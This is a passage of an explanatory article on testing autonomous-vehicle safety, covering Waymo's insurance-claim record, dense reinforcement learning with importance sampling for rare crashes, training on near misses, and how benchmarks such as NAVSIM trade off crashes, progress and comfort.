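Critics also ask whether the human average, which includes drunk drivers and old cars, is the right standard. Waymo replies that its cars replace the driving that happens now. Insurance claims provide a stricter test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest ones. For property damage, the reductions were 88% and 86%. Better safety equipment in newer cars therefore explains little of the difference.

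Waymo's software changes as the miles accumulate, so its record combines results from many versions. In a simulated test, a tester would restart the count after every change. Waymo replies that safety research commonly pools versions, that most of its miles are recent, and that it assesses each new version before release. More than a third of its miles come from the first half of 2026.

Pooling still hides an increase in the rate of a rare event. At the present pace, a version in use for one month drives about 17 million miles. Over that distance, the expected number of serious crashes is 0.2 at Waymo's average rate and 0.4 at double that rate, so one month of driving cannot show whether an update has doubled the risk of a serious crash. Doubling the rate of injuries of any kind would raise the expected number from about 11 to 23, which is much easier to notice.

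### The curse of rarity

Developers want to find such changes before a new version reaches the road. The main obstacle, which Liu and Feng (2024) describe in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, is that a driving scene has a huge number of possible configurations and very few of them are dangerous. At the human rate of reported crashes, a car that makes ten decisions a second at 30 miles per hour makes about 630 million decisions per crash. Nearly all the data from ordinary driving therefore contain no information about how to avoid a crash. Liu and Feng suggest training on more rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and making dangerous situations less common.

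Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, took the first approach. Their learner controls the traffic around the car under test. Most of the time, these vehicles drive as people do in recorded data. At a critical moment, the learner can make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car, more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because critical moments are rare. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes the non-critical steps from the training data. Suppose that in a drive of 1,000 steps, another vehicle is close enough to cause a crash only at steps 412, 413 and 790. The method deletes the other 997 steps and joins the remaining three, so that step 790 comes directly after step 413. It also removes any drive that has no critical steps.

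If a step is truly harmless, the learner's choice there does not affect the chance of a crash. The step contributes nothing to the gradient on average, but it adds noise. Deleting it makes the gradient estimate more precise without changing the average direction of learning.

The tests themselves still include whole drives. To recover the normal crash rate, the testers use importance sampling and give each drive the weight

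w = product over the critical steps of (normal probability of the manoeuvre / probability in the test)

Harmless steps do not change the weight, because the traffic behaves normally there and the ratio is 1. Suppose a driver in a certain position normally cuts in once in 1,000 times, and 5% of these manoeuvres end in a crash. The normal crash probability is 0.00005. If the learner raises the chance of cutting in to 10%, crashes happen in 0.5% of tests, but each has a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. The estimate is 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, which matches the normal crash probability. The testers can expect 100 crashes in 20,000 tests, whereas they would need 2 million tests with normal traffic.

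The estimate stays correct on average even if the program wrongly treats a dangerous moment as harmless. The traffic then behaves normally, so crashes from that moment occur at their normal rate and count in full, but they may be too rare to occur in a short test.

Feng and colleagues report that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also used it to test a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on highway and urban test tracks. The car reacted to virtual traffic, so the tests could include dangerous manoeuvres without endangering anyone. But if the recorded data contain no drivers who run red lights, weighting the data cannot add them to the tests.

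The same group later turned its methods into a proposed safety test for driverless cars. The test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), combines 14 prescribed situations with a drive through realistic traffic. Autoware passed 6 of the situations and crashed about once every 330 miles in traffic, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

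### Training on near misses

Training a self-driving car on a known problem can cause it to fail on a different version of that problem or in an entirely new way. Henry Liu, who leads the group, calls this the seesaw problem. Developers tend to respond by training on more crashes. According to Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), the group found that training works better when it also includes near misses. These are about 1,000 times as common as crashes in simulated tests, and each one includes a manoeuvre that worked.

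On the University of Michigan's test track, this approach improved the vehicle's safety performance by 90%. A percentage like this does not show how often the improved car crashes. A 90% cut in Autoware's crash rate from the 2025 test, for instance, would take the car from one crash in 330 miles to one in 3,300, which is still about 100 times the human rate.

A more capable driver can also take over when the risk is high, as the specialist controller did for the four-legged Go2. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert takes control during training whenever a learned "fear" signal passes a threshold, and the car then learns from what the expert did. In one simulated test, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle. Ordinary trial and error often led to an immediate collision, and similar failures remained even after long training.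 With the expert's interventions, the car first learned a reasonably safe way to drive and then practised on its own.

### Crashes, progress and comfort

A car can avoid crashing and still fail at its task. *CARGO* (2026) tested controllers on merging into traffic. In heavy traffic, its method had 56% fewer crashes than the best earlier method, but it completed the merge in only 31% of runs. Many of the other runs ended with neither a crash nor a merge. Real crash statistics also omit this kind of failure. They include a collision with a stopped taxi, but not a taxi that blocks the street for ten minutes.

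Conversely, a car that makes better progress may crash more often. *SAFER* (2026) tested its own method, which plans with a learned model of traffic, against three standard reinforcement learning algorithms in deliberately dangerous simulated traffic.

| Method | Reward | Share of road completed | Average speed | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 38.4 | 63.2% | 9.25 | 30.5% |
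| PPO | 38.4 | 62.7% | 9.94 | 32.0% |
| TD3 | 42.4 | 65.2% | 8.02 | 39.7% |
| SAFER | 49.0 | 74.5% | 10.0 | 31.4% |

TD3 earned 10% more reward than soft actor-critic but crashed 30% more often, even though it drove the slowest of the four methods. SAFER earned the most reward and drove the fastest, but crashed slightly more often than soft actor-critic. Another method, CurricuVLM, had the lowest crash rate in the full comparison, at 25.1%. It trains on a planned sequence of generated dangerous situations.

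Some benchmarks set the score to zero after a serious failure, so that comfort cannot make up for a collision within the same scene. NAVSIM, a widely used test of driving software, originally scored each scene as

no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe distance in time + 2 × comfort)/12

where each part lies between 0 and 1. The final score is an average over many scenes, however, and the trade-off returns there. A car that never collides and scores 0.88 in every scene has an average of 0.88. A car that collides in 1% of scenes and scores 0.90 in the rest has an average of 0.891, so it ranks higher.
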